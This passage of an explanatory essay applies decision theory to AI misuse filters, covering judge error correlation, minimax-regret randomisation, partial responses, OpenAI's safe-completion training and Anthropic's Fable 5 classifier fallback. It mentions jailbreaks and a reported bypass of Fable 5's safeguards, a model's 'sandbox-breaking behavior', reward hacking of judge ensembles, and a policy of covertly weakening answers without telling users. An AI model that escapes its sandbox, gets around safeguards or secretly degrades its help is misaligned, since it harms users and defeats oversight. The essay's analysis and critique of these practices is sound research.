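Using better models does not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three strongest judges were models from different companies. They were right 91% to 93% of the time on the main dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority verdict was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

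Choosing judges from different model families helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how often two models both accept the same false claim. In one test, which read the models' internal activations, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But different-family pairs still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, because joint mistakes also depend on how often each model errs by itself.

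Gorbett and colleagues also bound how often these shared mistakes occur without labels. They give both models a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake, so the frequency of such cases is a lower bound. The upper bound is how often the two models accept at least one claim in common. They prove that no tighter bounds are possible without labels or further assumptions.

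The lower bound is of little use for judging intent. If the same cover story misleads two models, both will accept "this sender is honest" and reject "this sender means harm". Because their answers are consistent, the lower bound stays at zero even though both models are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for numerical scores, finding that without an outside reference or extra assumptions, neither the scores nor the disagreement between judges can identify an error that all the judges share.

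### Judges as evidence about unresolved cases

A judge can still help if it sees something that the system did not. Suppose a model reads the investigators' files and flags 90% of the confirmed malicious senders, 5% of the cleared ones and 22% of the unresolved ones. If it is equally good at recognising both kinds of sender in the unresolved files, the malicious share there is

m₀ = (22% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = 20%.

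The misuse rate of the class is then 0.8%, and the system should help.

The calculation assumes that, among senders with the same intent, the model's verdict is unrelated to whether investigators resolved the case. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) studies a condition of this kind, for instance when a model predicts the ratings of users who never left one, and warns that it may hold only approximately. The assumption is doubtful here too, because a criminal who leaves few traces is harder both for investigators to catch and for the model to flag. If the model flags only 45% of the malicious senders among the unresolved cases, m₀ is 42.5%, the misuse rate is about 1.5%, and the system should refuse.

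Dell and Rambachan recommend allowing such assumptions to fail by a limited amount, reporting the resulting range, and stating how large a failure would overturn the conclusion. In this example, the decision changes if the model flags fewer than about 69% of the malicious senders in the unresolved files. Investigators could check the model's rate against that threshold by planting realistic cases with known answers, but those cases would have to imitate criminals they have never identified.

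### Classifiers that output a range

Some researchers have built classifiers that output a set of probabilities, called a *credal set*, instead of a single number. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tune five versions of a model on the same data with different settings. For each possible answer, they record the lowest and highest probability that any version gives it. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative.

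They also give a rule for when errors have a known cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k, and abstaining is worth 0. If P is the lowest probability that the answer is correct, the worst expected value of answering is

P − k(1 − P) = P(1 + k) − k,

which is at least zero when

P ≥ k/(1 + k).

On a set of reading-comprehension questions, one model answered 54% of them with 93% accuracy when k was 0.5. When k was 4, it answered 16% and got them all right.

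For requests that could be malicious, a correct answer means helping an honest sender and a wrong one means helping a malicious sender, so k is h/b. The threshold k/(1 + k) then equals 1 − p*, and the system should help only if the upper bound on the misuse rate is at most the break-even rate, p*. In the running example, k is 99, so the threshold is 99%. The lowest probability that a sender is honest is 96.8%, so the system refuses everyone.

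The rule is a form of maximin, so it gives no weight to what honest senders lose. An operator can use a credal classifier without this rule by putting the two ends of the classifier's range into the minimax-regret formula.

That works only if the range includes all the misuse rates consistent with the data, and the range of estimates from different models generally does not. Five classifiers trained on the resolved cases with different settings might estimate misuse rates between 0.18% and 0.24%. All five estimates would favor helping everyone, because they all rest on the assumption that the unresolved senders are similar to the resolved ones. The audit's upper bound of 3.2% is more than ten times the highest of these estimates.

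In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) build sets containing every probability distribution that fits the nearby training examples almost as well as the best-fitting one. The distance they allow from the best fit is inversely proportional to the amount of nearby evidence. This is a sensible way to represent uncertainty from scarce or unfamiliar data. But with unlimited resolved cases, the set would shrink to a single misuse rate, while the interval from the audit would remain three percentage points wide as long as 3% of cases stayed unresolved.

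Manchingal and colleagues found another reason not to confuse agreement with safety. When they tested their method on 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, one model committed to an answer on 97.2% of the harmful prompts and 38.4% of the harmless ones. On the harmful prompts it committed to refusals, which all five versions had learned to give. They conclude that commitment measures "the model's agreement with itself" and cannot be used to detect harm.

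An operator can make the range more useful by training the versions on different assumptions about the missing cases. A version trained on data that count all 3,000 unresolved senders as honest would estimate a misuse rate of 0.2%, and one trained on data that count them all as malicious would estimate 3.2%. Disagreement between these two does measure the uncertainty the audit left unresolved, and using it again results in helping 26.7% of senders. Manchingal and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which the versions are trained to disagree according to explicit hypotheses about how new data might differ. A classifier built this way could produce a separate range for each of thousands of request classes, although any mistakes in the investigators' verdicts would still affect every version.

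## Working from a small audit sample and deciding whether to randomise

The audit in the running example covered all 100,000 requests. Many operators could investigate only a random sample, so they would have to estimate both ends of the interval for the misuse rate. If investigators confirm misuse in 8 of 1,000 sampled requests, the confirmed share is 0.8%, but a different sample could easily have given 0.5% or 1.1%.

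An operator could widen the interval by two standard errors at each end and proceed as before. This gives some protection against an unlucky sample, but the width then depends on a conventional confidence level that is unrelated to the benefit b or the harm h. In Wald's statistical decision theory, the operator instead chooses a *decision rule* before the audit, which sets the share of senders to help for every possible audit result. For each possible state of the world, the operator averages a rule's regret over all the samples the audit might draw. The minimax-regret rule is the one whose largest average regret across those states is smallest.

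### The standard model

*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) sets out the simplest problem of this kind. The decision maker wants to know the true gain, μ*, but can estimate only a related quantity, μ, which is within a known distance k of μ*. The estimate, μ̂, is normally distributed around μ with a known standard error, σ. More data of the same kind reduce σ but leave k unchanged.

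In an audit, μ is the gain from helping at the midpoint of the interval for the misuse rate, and k is half the difference between the highest and lowest possible gains. In the running example, μ is −0.7 and k is 1.5. If the operator already knew that 3% of cases go unresolved, sampling error would hardly matter, because a sample of 1,000 requests would give a standard error of about 0.14, less than a tenth of k.

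Sampling error matters more when investigators resolve nearly every case. Suppose a better team audits a random sample from a much larger class, again with b = 1 and h = 99. The team confirms misuse in 0.8% of cases, and the operator knows from long experience that the team fails to resolve 0.5%. The estimated misuse rate is then between 0.8% and 1.3%, and the gain is between −0.3 and 0.2, so μ̂ = −0.05 and k = 0.25.

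Stoye found the minimax-regret rule for such problems in 2012. If k is no larger than σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the system should help everyone when μ̂ is positive and refuse everyone when it is negative, exactly as if k were zero. If k is larger, the system should help a share of senders equal to

Φ(μ̂/√(2k²/π − σ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With 4,000 audited requests, σ is 0.141 and k/σ is about 1.8, so the rule randomises. The term 2k²/π is 0.0398 and σ² is 0.0198, so the square root of their difference is 0.141. The share is Φ(−0.05/0.141), or 36.2%. The next table shows how the answer changes with audit size if the findings stay the same.

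| Requests audited | Standard error σ | k/σ | Share helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.282 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.141 | 1.8 | 36.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.089 | 2.8 | 39.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.040 | 6.3 | 39.9% |

If the operator knew the bounds exactly, the earlier formula for mixing would give 40%.

### Why a larger audit leads to more randomising

It can be right for an operator to refuse everyone after a small audit but help 39% of senders after a larger one with the same findings. Yata (2023) explains in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* that a rule that gives everyone the same response becomes too predictable when the estimate is precise. Suppose μ is slightly below zero but the true gain is 0.2. An operator with a very large audit would refuse everyone almost every time, and so would almost always be wrong. With a small audit, μ̂ would be positive in some samples and negative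 in others, so the operator's decision would already vary at random.

Stoye's formula supplies the random variation that a precise estimate lacks. Yata shows that the formula is equivalent to adding artificial noise to the estimate until its standard deviation reaches the cut-off, about 0.8k, and then following the sign of the result. An operator with 10,000 audited requests could get the same effect by picking about 2,000 of them at random, ignoring the rest, and helping everyone or nobody depending on the sign of the new estimate.

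Judged by maximum regret, discarding four fifths of an audit is better than using all of it to choose one response. Once k/σ is past the cut-off, the smallest achievable maximum regret is k/2, here 0.125 per request. If the operator instead follows the sign of the full estimate, its maximum regret is 0.143 with 10,000 audited requests and 0.179 with 50,000, and approaches 0.25 as the audit grows.

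The smallest achievable maximum regret is k/2, and auditing more than about 2,000 requests does not reduce it because k stays the same.

### Every rule is admissible

Statisticians often start by discarding *inadmissible* rules, those dominated by another rule. When the data identify the gain, this removes many rules. In the simplest case, with a single normal estimate, it leaves only rules that help everyone if the estimate exceeds some fixed threshold and nobody otherwise.

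Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that every rule is admissible under partial identification, however eccentric. For example, an operator could choose to help everyone only when the audit finds a lot of misuse, and no other rule would dominate that one.

To prove this, suppose a second rule dominates the first, and take any value of μ so close to zero that the true gain could be positive or negative. If the gain is positive, the second rule must help at least as large a share of senders as the first, averaged over possible samples. If the gain is negative, it must help at most as large a share. The distribution of audit results depends only on μ, so it is the same in both cases, and the two rules must help the same average share. With normal errors, two rules that help the same average share at every μ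 in some range must be the same rule.

The last step does not hold for every kind of data. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example with bounded errors in which another rule dominates tossing a coin. In the normal model, though, no filter is dominated, so an operator cannot use that fact to defend its choice of filter.

### Maximin ignores the audit

The same paper shows that maximin leads the operator to ignore its data. With exact bounds, an operator using maximin would help if the whole interval for the misuse rate lay below the break-even rate. With a sample, it would refuse everyone whatever the audit found, even if a million requests included no misuse. Refusing is worth 0 in every state, while any rule that sometimes helps has a negative average value in the states where helping does harm, because normally distributed errors give even those states some chance of producing a reassuring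 audit.

Savage and Manski made this objection to maximin in simpler settings. Montiel Olea and colleagues extend it to partial identification, where being cautious about unresolved cases can keep an operator from learning from the resolved ones.

### Many rules minimise maximum regret

Minimax regret uses the data, but it doesn't always single out one rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when k is large enough relative to σ, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest maximum regret. They construct one besides Stoye's, and any weighted average of the two is also optimal. Every optimal rule that depends only on the estimate, and never helps fewer people when the estimate improves, has to randomise for some audit results.

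Optimal rules can lead to different decisions from the same audit. Suppose investigators audit 10,000 requests and confirm misuse in 105, which puts the estimated misuse rate between 1.05% and 1.55%. That whole range is above the break-even rate, but the system would still help about 4% of senders under Stoye's rule, while it would refuse everyone under the new rule.

The new rule is a straight line between two cut-offs. The system refuses everyone if μ̂ is below −k\*, helps everyone if μ̂ is above k\*, and in between helps a share equal to

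(μ̂ + k\*)/(2k\*).

The cut-off k\* is the positive solution of

k\* = k(1 − 2Φ(−k\*/σ)).

k\* is always smaller than k. With 4,000 audited requests, k\* is 0.221 and the system helps 38.7% of senders, compared with 36.2% under Stoye's rule. With 10,000, it helps 39.9%.

Stoye's rule randomises after every possible result, though the share may be very close to 0% or 100%. The straight-line rule randomises only if the estimated bounds on the gain include zero, and not always then. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that any other optimal rule of the same general shape randomises over a wider range of estimates, which makes the straight-line rule the *least-randomising* in a broad class. They want such a rule because policymakers may dislike giving a policy to only part of a population. Someone whose first priority is to minimise maximum regret, and whose second is to avoid randomising, would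 choose it.

*Profiled regret* gives another reason to prefer it. Montiel Olea and colleagues also calculate this measure, the worst average regret at a fixed value of μ, because ordinary maximum regret depends only on the hardest state, where all the optimal rules tie. In the example, tossing a coin has a profiled regret of 0.125 when μ is zero, the same as the optimal rules. But if μ were −1, which corresponds to confirmed misuse in 1.75% of cases, the coin's profiled regret would be 0.625, while a rule that used the audit would almost always refuse, so its profiled regret would be close to zero.

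For a wide range of k and σ, the least-randomising rule has lower profiled regret than Stoye's rule at every μ except zero. For other values of k and σ, Stoye's rule can do better when μ is near zero, but the least-randomising rule does better when μ is far from zero. An operator that decides to randomise therefore has good reason to use the least-randomising rule.

### Using evidence from other classes

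An operator may have audited questions about browser flaws but not questions about router flaws. Yata's main theorem covers such problems. It allows several estimates and many kinds of assumption about how they relate to the unknown gain, as long as the set of possible states is convex and symmetric around zero. The solution has the same structure as Stoye's. The operator combines the estimates into one weighted sum and randomises only if the identification problem is large relative to the sampling error.

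Montiel Olea and colleagues work out how a policymaker should weight results from several countries when deciding for another. They assume that the effects in two countries differ by at most a constant times the difference in the countries' characteristics. If the constant is small, similar countries and precise estimates get more weight, but if it is large, the best rule uses only the most similar country and randomises the decision. An operator could treat audited request classes as the countries, but it would need a defensible measure of how similar two classes are.

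Qiu and Stoye apply the model to data on student subsidies in Colombia. Students qualified if they met one threshold for ability and another for family wealth. The data show the subsidy's effect on students right at the thresholds, and the decision is whether to raise the ability threshold, which would exclude students somewhat above it. Qiu and Stoye try three possible increases, each with three assumptions about how quickly the effect can change with ability. In five of the nine combinations, the rule keeps the threshold unchanged. In the other four, it raises the threshold with a probability between 6% and 24%. The 24% comes from a combination where the estimated loss is $6,359 per student but k is $12,237, so the true effect could well be a gain.

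Audits produce counts, which are only approximately normal, and the approximation is poor when investigators confirm only a few cases. Statisticians usually justify such approximations by studying what happens as the sample grows without limit. But here σ then shrinks to zero while k stays the same, and too many rules reach the same worst-case regret for the theory to help anyone choose among them.

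*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) avoids this by studying a sequence of problems in which k shrinks at the same rate as σ, so that neither source of error dominates the other. It also concentrates on the values of μ at which the choice is hardest. Under these conditions, the rules for the normal model are approximately optimal when an operator puts estimates into them.

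When a dataset is so large that identification is the only real problem, the recommended approach is to insert the estimated bounds into the formula for known bounds. This applies to the running example and to the better team's audit once it reaches 10,000 requests, where the two approaches give 40% and 39.9%. The more elaborate rules are useful mainly for small audits with few unresolved cases.

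### Before or after the draw

All of these rules minimise regret averaged over the audits that the operator might have carried out. Opocher stresses that this guarantee applies to the method of producing recommendations, not to the recommendation from a particular sample. This weakens the argument for refusing everyone after an audit of 1,000 requests. Before the audit, random sampling kept the operator from being predictably wrong. That protection is gone once the sample has been drawn, and every honest sender is refused even though the misuse rate may be only 0.8%.

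Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, compare judging regret before and after seeing the data. They assume a single prior for what the data can reveal and allow every possible belief about what the data cannot. They find that randomising can still be optimal after seeing the data, even though an ordinary Bayesian would gain nothing from randomising at that point. If the gain could be positive or negative at the values of μ that the prior allows, randomising is the only optimal choice after seeing the data.

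However, "after seeing the data" still means before the random draw. Whether randomising still looks good after the draw depends on how the system randomises. Suppose the operator knows that the gain is between −0.3 and 0.2, and holds one lottery for the whole class, with a 40% chance of helping everyone. The expected regret is at most 0.12. But after the lottery, the system either helps everyone, with a possible regret of 0.3, or refuses everyone, with a possible regret of 0.2. An operator who judges the outcome after the draw would do better to refuse everyone from the start.

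If the system instead randomly splits thousands of senders 40 to 60, chance still decides how each sender is treated but hardly affects the totals. The regret for the class is at most about 0.12 per request, whether it is measured before or after the draw.

The case for splitting becomes stronger if large regrets count more than proportionally. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, square the regret before averaging it over possible samples, which penalises rules that do well after some audits and very badly after others. The best rule is then always a split, however small k is. The share to help is

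e^(2at)/(1 + e^(2at)),

where t is μ̂/σ and a is a number that depends on k/σ. It is 1.23 when k is zero and lower otherwise, so a wider identified set moves the share towards one half. After the audit of 1,000 requests, t is about −0.18. The system would help between 39% and 50% of senders, whereas the rule for unsquared regret has it refuse them all.

Kitagawa and colleagues square the regret of the split as a whole, after the individual draws have averaged out. With exact bounds of −0.3 and 0.2, the best split still helps 40% of the class, because equal regrets remain equal after squaring. If a single lottery decides for the whole class, squaring lowers the best chance of helping everyone from 40% to about 31%, because the larger loss now weighs more. An operator who especially dislikes large mistakes therefore has a stronger reason to split the class instead of using a single lottery.

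### Should a filter randomise?

The main argument for randomising is that it diversifies. In the example, helping with a random 40% of requests limits regret to 0.12 per request, compared with 0.2 for refusing everyone and 0.3 for helping everyone. The drawback is that, in hindsight, one of those two simple policies would nearly always have done better.

Randomising can also produce outcome data. If chance alone decides who gets help, those helped and those refused are otherwise alike on average, so the operator can compare their outcomes. Suppose the system helps 40,000 accounts and refuses 60,000, and investigators later trace attacks to 60 of the first group and 75 of the second. The rates are 0.15% and 0.125%, which suggests that the help led to attacks by an extra 0.025% of accounts. But the standard error of that difference is about 0.024 percentage points, so even with 100,000 randomised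 accounts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Undetected attacks would weaken the comparison further.

The value of such data does not by itself justify helping 40% of senders. Helping a random 1% would also give the operator some cases to learn from, at much lower risk. If the possible harm is mass death, nobody should run this experiment at all.

Qiu and Stoye call randomising "a maybe controversial feature" of minimax regret, partly because it treats people in the same position differently. Two engineers could send the same question on the same day, and only one would get an answer. The operator can reply that both had the same chance, and that refusing both for the sake of equality would take the answer away from one engineer without helping the other. That seems right for the engineers, but potential victims of misuse would gain from the extra refusal.

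Explaining the decision is harder. An operator can publish its bounds and its rule, but any reason it gives the second engineer for the refusal would apply equally to the first. The second engineer has nothing to correct and no grounds for appeal except that the random draw went against them. Refusing a cover letter this way would be a nuisance, but refusing a hospital that is trying to repair its computers during an attack would be hard to defend.

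The most serious practical problem is that people can ask again. If the system makes a fresh draw each time, with a 40% chance of helping, someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting help at least once. Suppose honest senders ask only once, while malicious ones ask five times. Per sender, the policy then loses about 0.33 if the misuse rate is 0.8% and about 0.79 if it is 1.3%. Helping everyone would gain 0.2 at the lower rate and lose 0.3 at the higher one, and refusing everyone would score 0 at both. Randomising with a fresh draw for each request is therefore worse than both helping everyone and refusing everyone at either misuse rate.

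To stop users from repeating a request until the system helps, the operator has to fix the draw for each account and task. The system can combine the account's identifier, a label for the task and a secret key into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but never changes. If the operator wants to help 40% of accounts, the system helps those with numbers below 0.4. Asking again gives the same answer, and so does rewording the question if the label refers to the task rather than the exact text. If the operator later raises the share to 50% because of new evidence, accounts that already had access keep it, and those with numbers between 0.4 and 0.5 gain it.

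A fixed draw still fails if one person can open five accounts, or if someone who gets an answer passes it on. So splitting a class makes sense only where new accounts are hard to get, the answers are of little use to anyone but the person who asked, and the harms are moderate losses that add up across many requests. Where accounts are free and anonymous, the operator should give everyone the response with the smaller maximum regret, which in this example is refusal.

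## Adding responses between full help and refusal

A fractional rule gives some senders everything they ask for and others nothing. The operator could instead give every sender part of what they ask for. An *intermediate response* is anything between full help and refusal, such as general guidance or an answer from a less capable model. When asked about the software flaw, the system might explain how to check whether a computer is affected and how to install the fix, but leave out how an attacker would exploit the flaw.

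### The example with three responses

Suppose this intermediate response keeps 60% of the benefit to honest senders and 5% of the harm from malicious ones (both figures are invented). With b = 1 and h = 99, its gain per request is

0.6(1 − p) − 4.95p = 0.6 − 5.55p.

The audit still puts the misuse rate p between 0.2% and 3.2%.

| Policy | Gain if p is 0.2% | Gain if p is 3.2% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
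| Help everyone | 0.8 | −2.2 | 2.62 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Intermediate response for everyone | 0.589 | 0.422 | 0.211 |
| Full help for 7.5%, intermediate response for the rest | 0.605 | 0.227 | 0.195 |

The intermediate response has a maximum regret of 0.211, compared with 0.587 for the best random mix of full help and refusal. Its maximum regret is lower because it does fairly well when misuse is rare and better than full help or refusal when misuse is common, even though the operator knows no more about anyone's intent than before. The maximum regret of helping everyone rises from 2.2 to 2.62, because the best response at a misuse rate of 3.2% now gains 0.422 instead of 0.

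Adding a third response removes most of the benefit of randomising. With two responses, randomising reduced maximum regret by 213 per 1,000 requests compared with refusing everyone. With three, mixing in some full help reduces it by 16. That is a small benefit for a rule that treats identical senders differently and has to stop them from repeating requests to get the better answer.

The criteria that gave different answers when the only options were full help and refusal now all select the intermediate response. It has a positive gain at every misuse rate in the interval, so it dominates refusal, and maximin selects it. Both analysts with default priors also choose it, although one had wanted to refuse everyone and the other to help everyone. At their mean misuse rates of 1.7% and 0.59%, it gains 0.51 and 0.57 respectively, more than full help or refusal.

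Full help is still the best response if p is below about 0.42%, which would mean that fewer than 224 of the 3,000 unresolved senders were malicious. Adding the intermediate response makes some earlier conclusions less secure. The 20-point cap on the unresolved cases was enough to justify helping when the only alternative was refusing, but under that cap full help has a maximum regret of 0.36, against 0.21 for the intermediate response.

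### When partial help is worth giving

Let f be the share of the benefit that an intermediate response keeps and g the share of the harm. It is better than refusing when

p < fb/(fb + gh),

and better than full help when

p > (1 − f)b/((1 − f)b + (1 − g)h).

In the example, these limits are 10.8% and 0.42%. A range of misuse rates lies between them whenever f is greater than g. Helping a random 60% of senders keeps 60% of the benefit and 60% of the harm, so f equals g and the range disappears. General guidance can do better than random selection because it can leave out the details that attackers need most.

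The estimate of g does not have to be precise. If the response kept 18% of the harm, it would still be better than refusing at every misuse rate in the interval. If it kept 30%, its maximum regret would be 0.37. It would be worse than randomising between full help and refusal only if it kept more than about 37% of the harm. But the operator has to count what a malicious sender can assemble from several partial answers, which may be much more than any one of them contains.

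A partial response must remove much more of the harm when that harm is catastrophic. In the earlier class with h = 1,000,000 and up to one malicious sender in 1,000, a response that keeps 60% of the benefit must remove more than 99.94% of the harm to be better than refusing at every misuse rate in that range.

### Training a model on what it says

OpenAI used to train the models behind ChatGPT to judge a user's intent from the prompt and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5. The paper illustrates the weakness of the old approach with two requests for the same calculations for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

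*Safe-completion* training teaches the model three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. When the content is restricted, it gives high-level guidance without operational detail. When it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, and the test is now whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. GPT-5 withheld the numbers for the pyrotechnic charge but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered a circuit template with the values left blank.

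In the later stage of training, the model earns a reward equal to

safety × helpfulness,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer scores 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, while general guidance scores 1 and 0.6. The guidance earns more, by 0.6 to 0.5. A well-explained refusal also earns something, because the helpfulness score includes indirect help such as safer alternatives.

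The reward contains no misuse rate, so the policy's writers have to build their view of it into the definition of "unsafe". The reward also never falls below zero, so the worst possible answer scores the same as a useless refusal, whereas in the payoff model it could lose 99 or 1,000,000. A full answer with a 70% chance of a perfect score and a 30% chance of counting as a severe violation would average 0.7 and score higher than the guidance.

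Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A model sorted these by apparent intent into benign, dual-use and malicious. The researchers compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

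| Comparison | Training method | Share of responses rated safe | How often reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The mistakes of models that learned safe completion were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model put 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers in the two most harmful of four categories, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Misuse that an operator's safeguards miss therefore does less harm.

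The helpfulness results are harder to translate into b. On a four-point scale that excluded unsafe answers, the controlled model improved slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. But a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so part of the large gain probably comes from politer and more informative refusals. Such refusals benefit honest people who phrase their requests badly. The three intent levels describe only how prompts are worded, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit or harm a partial answer keeps in a given request class.

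OpenAI still considers intent in some cases. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information it would give to others.

### Falling back to a less capable model

Anthropic's intermediate response is to have a second model answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, the large-scale extraction of a model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, which was then the next most capable model. Since h counts only added harm, this arrangement works if the weaker model gives malicious senders little they could not get elsewhere.

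Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests because it wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly, and a broad filter was faster to build than a precise one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a second reason. Many *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, unlock only a narrow range of behaviour. If the filter also blocks a wide range of probably benign requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, a minor jailbreak may unlock only those requests.

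The payoff model gives another reason to use a sensitive trigger. In the running example, the system should start refusing at a misuse rate of 1% if refusal is the only alternative to full help, but it should switch to the intermediate response, if it has one, at 0.42%. With the intermediate response, an honest sender loses 40% of the benefit in a false alarm instead of all of it, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms.

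This argument holds only if the fallback happens. It was automatic in Anthropic's apps, but *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells software developers to request it in every call. If a developer forgets, flagged calls get a refusal, even though the filter was tuned for the much milder consequence of a fallback.

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users because the company had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of the model, reports that the testing company Vals AI received refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

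The same tests roughly show how much benefit the fallback kept. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Fable refused at most 44.44% of the questions, and the fallback added 37.62 points, so Opus must have answered at least 84% of the refused questions correctly. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% for those that the safeguards diverted to Opus. This comparison is loose because the two groups contained different tasks, but it suggests that users lost more on long tasks than on exam questions.

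### Revisions to the fallback

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model and restored it on 1 July with a stricter classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

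Anthropic's own tests suggest the direct benefit was small. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of exploiting a flaw. Blocking this behaviour therefore removed very little h, unless the bypass would have led to something worse.

The largest change in the other direction came in August, when an update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described benign uses in more detail with advice from outside and internal experts, and retrained the classifier. Users could then get Fable's answers to most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology.

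The 85% figure does not measure accuracy. A filter could produce fewer fallbacks by separating benign requests from dangerous ones more precisely, which raises the benefit without adding harm, or by letting more of both through. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate for missed requests.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Opus 5 now answers in Fable's place. In these fields, a legitimate project and a dangerous one could begin with the same request. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

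Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the current arrangements, which also cover Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A large fraction of dual-use biology requests and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI still go to Opus 5, while requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques go to Opus 4.8. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the general-release model keeps its biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and that vetted organisations can apply for a version with fewer safeguards.

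### Limits that users cannot see

Fable 5 launched with another intermediate response. When the system detected work on developing advanced AI models, it weakened its answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball described it as "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the policy would also weaken help for people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

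*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, distinguished between the hidden limits and the visible ones. It called the biology and cybersecurity filters sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was consistent in doing so.

Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding them. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust, because people can probe it to find its boundaries, and that a robust one takes time to build. The company thought it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

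Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn where the boundary is, but it also changes b. A researcher who knows that an answer comes from a weaker model can check it or go elsewhere. Without that knowledge, the researcher may spend a week following bad advice, so the intermediate response could be worse than a refusal. Secrecy also harms people whose requests the system never flags, since they cannot be sure they are getting its best answer. With 0.03% of traffic affected, the loss of trust among the other 99.97% may well have been the greater harm.

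### How people react to different refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!*, the study of chatbot users that supplied the camper and criminal examples, seems at first to support this sort of concealment. It had 480 people rate 3,840 responses to queries with an assigned benign or malicious motive. It compared full compliance with a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a related topic, and *partial compliance*, which is a general answer without actionable details.

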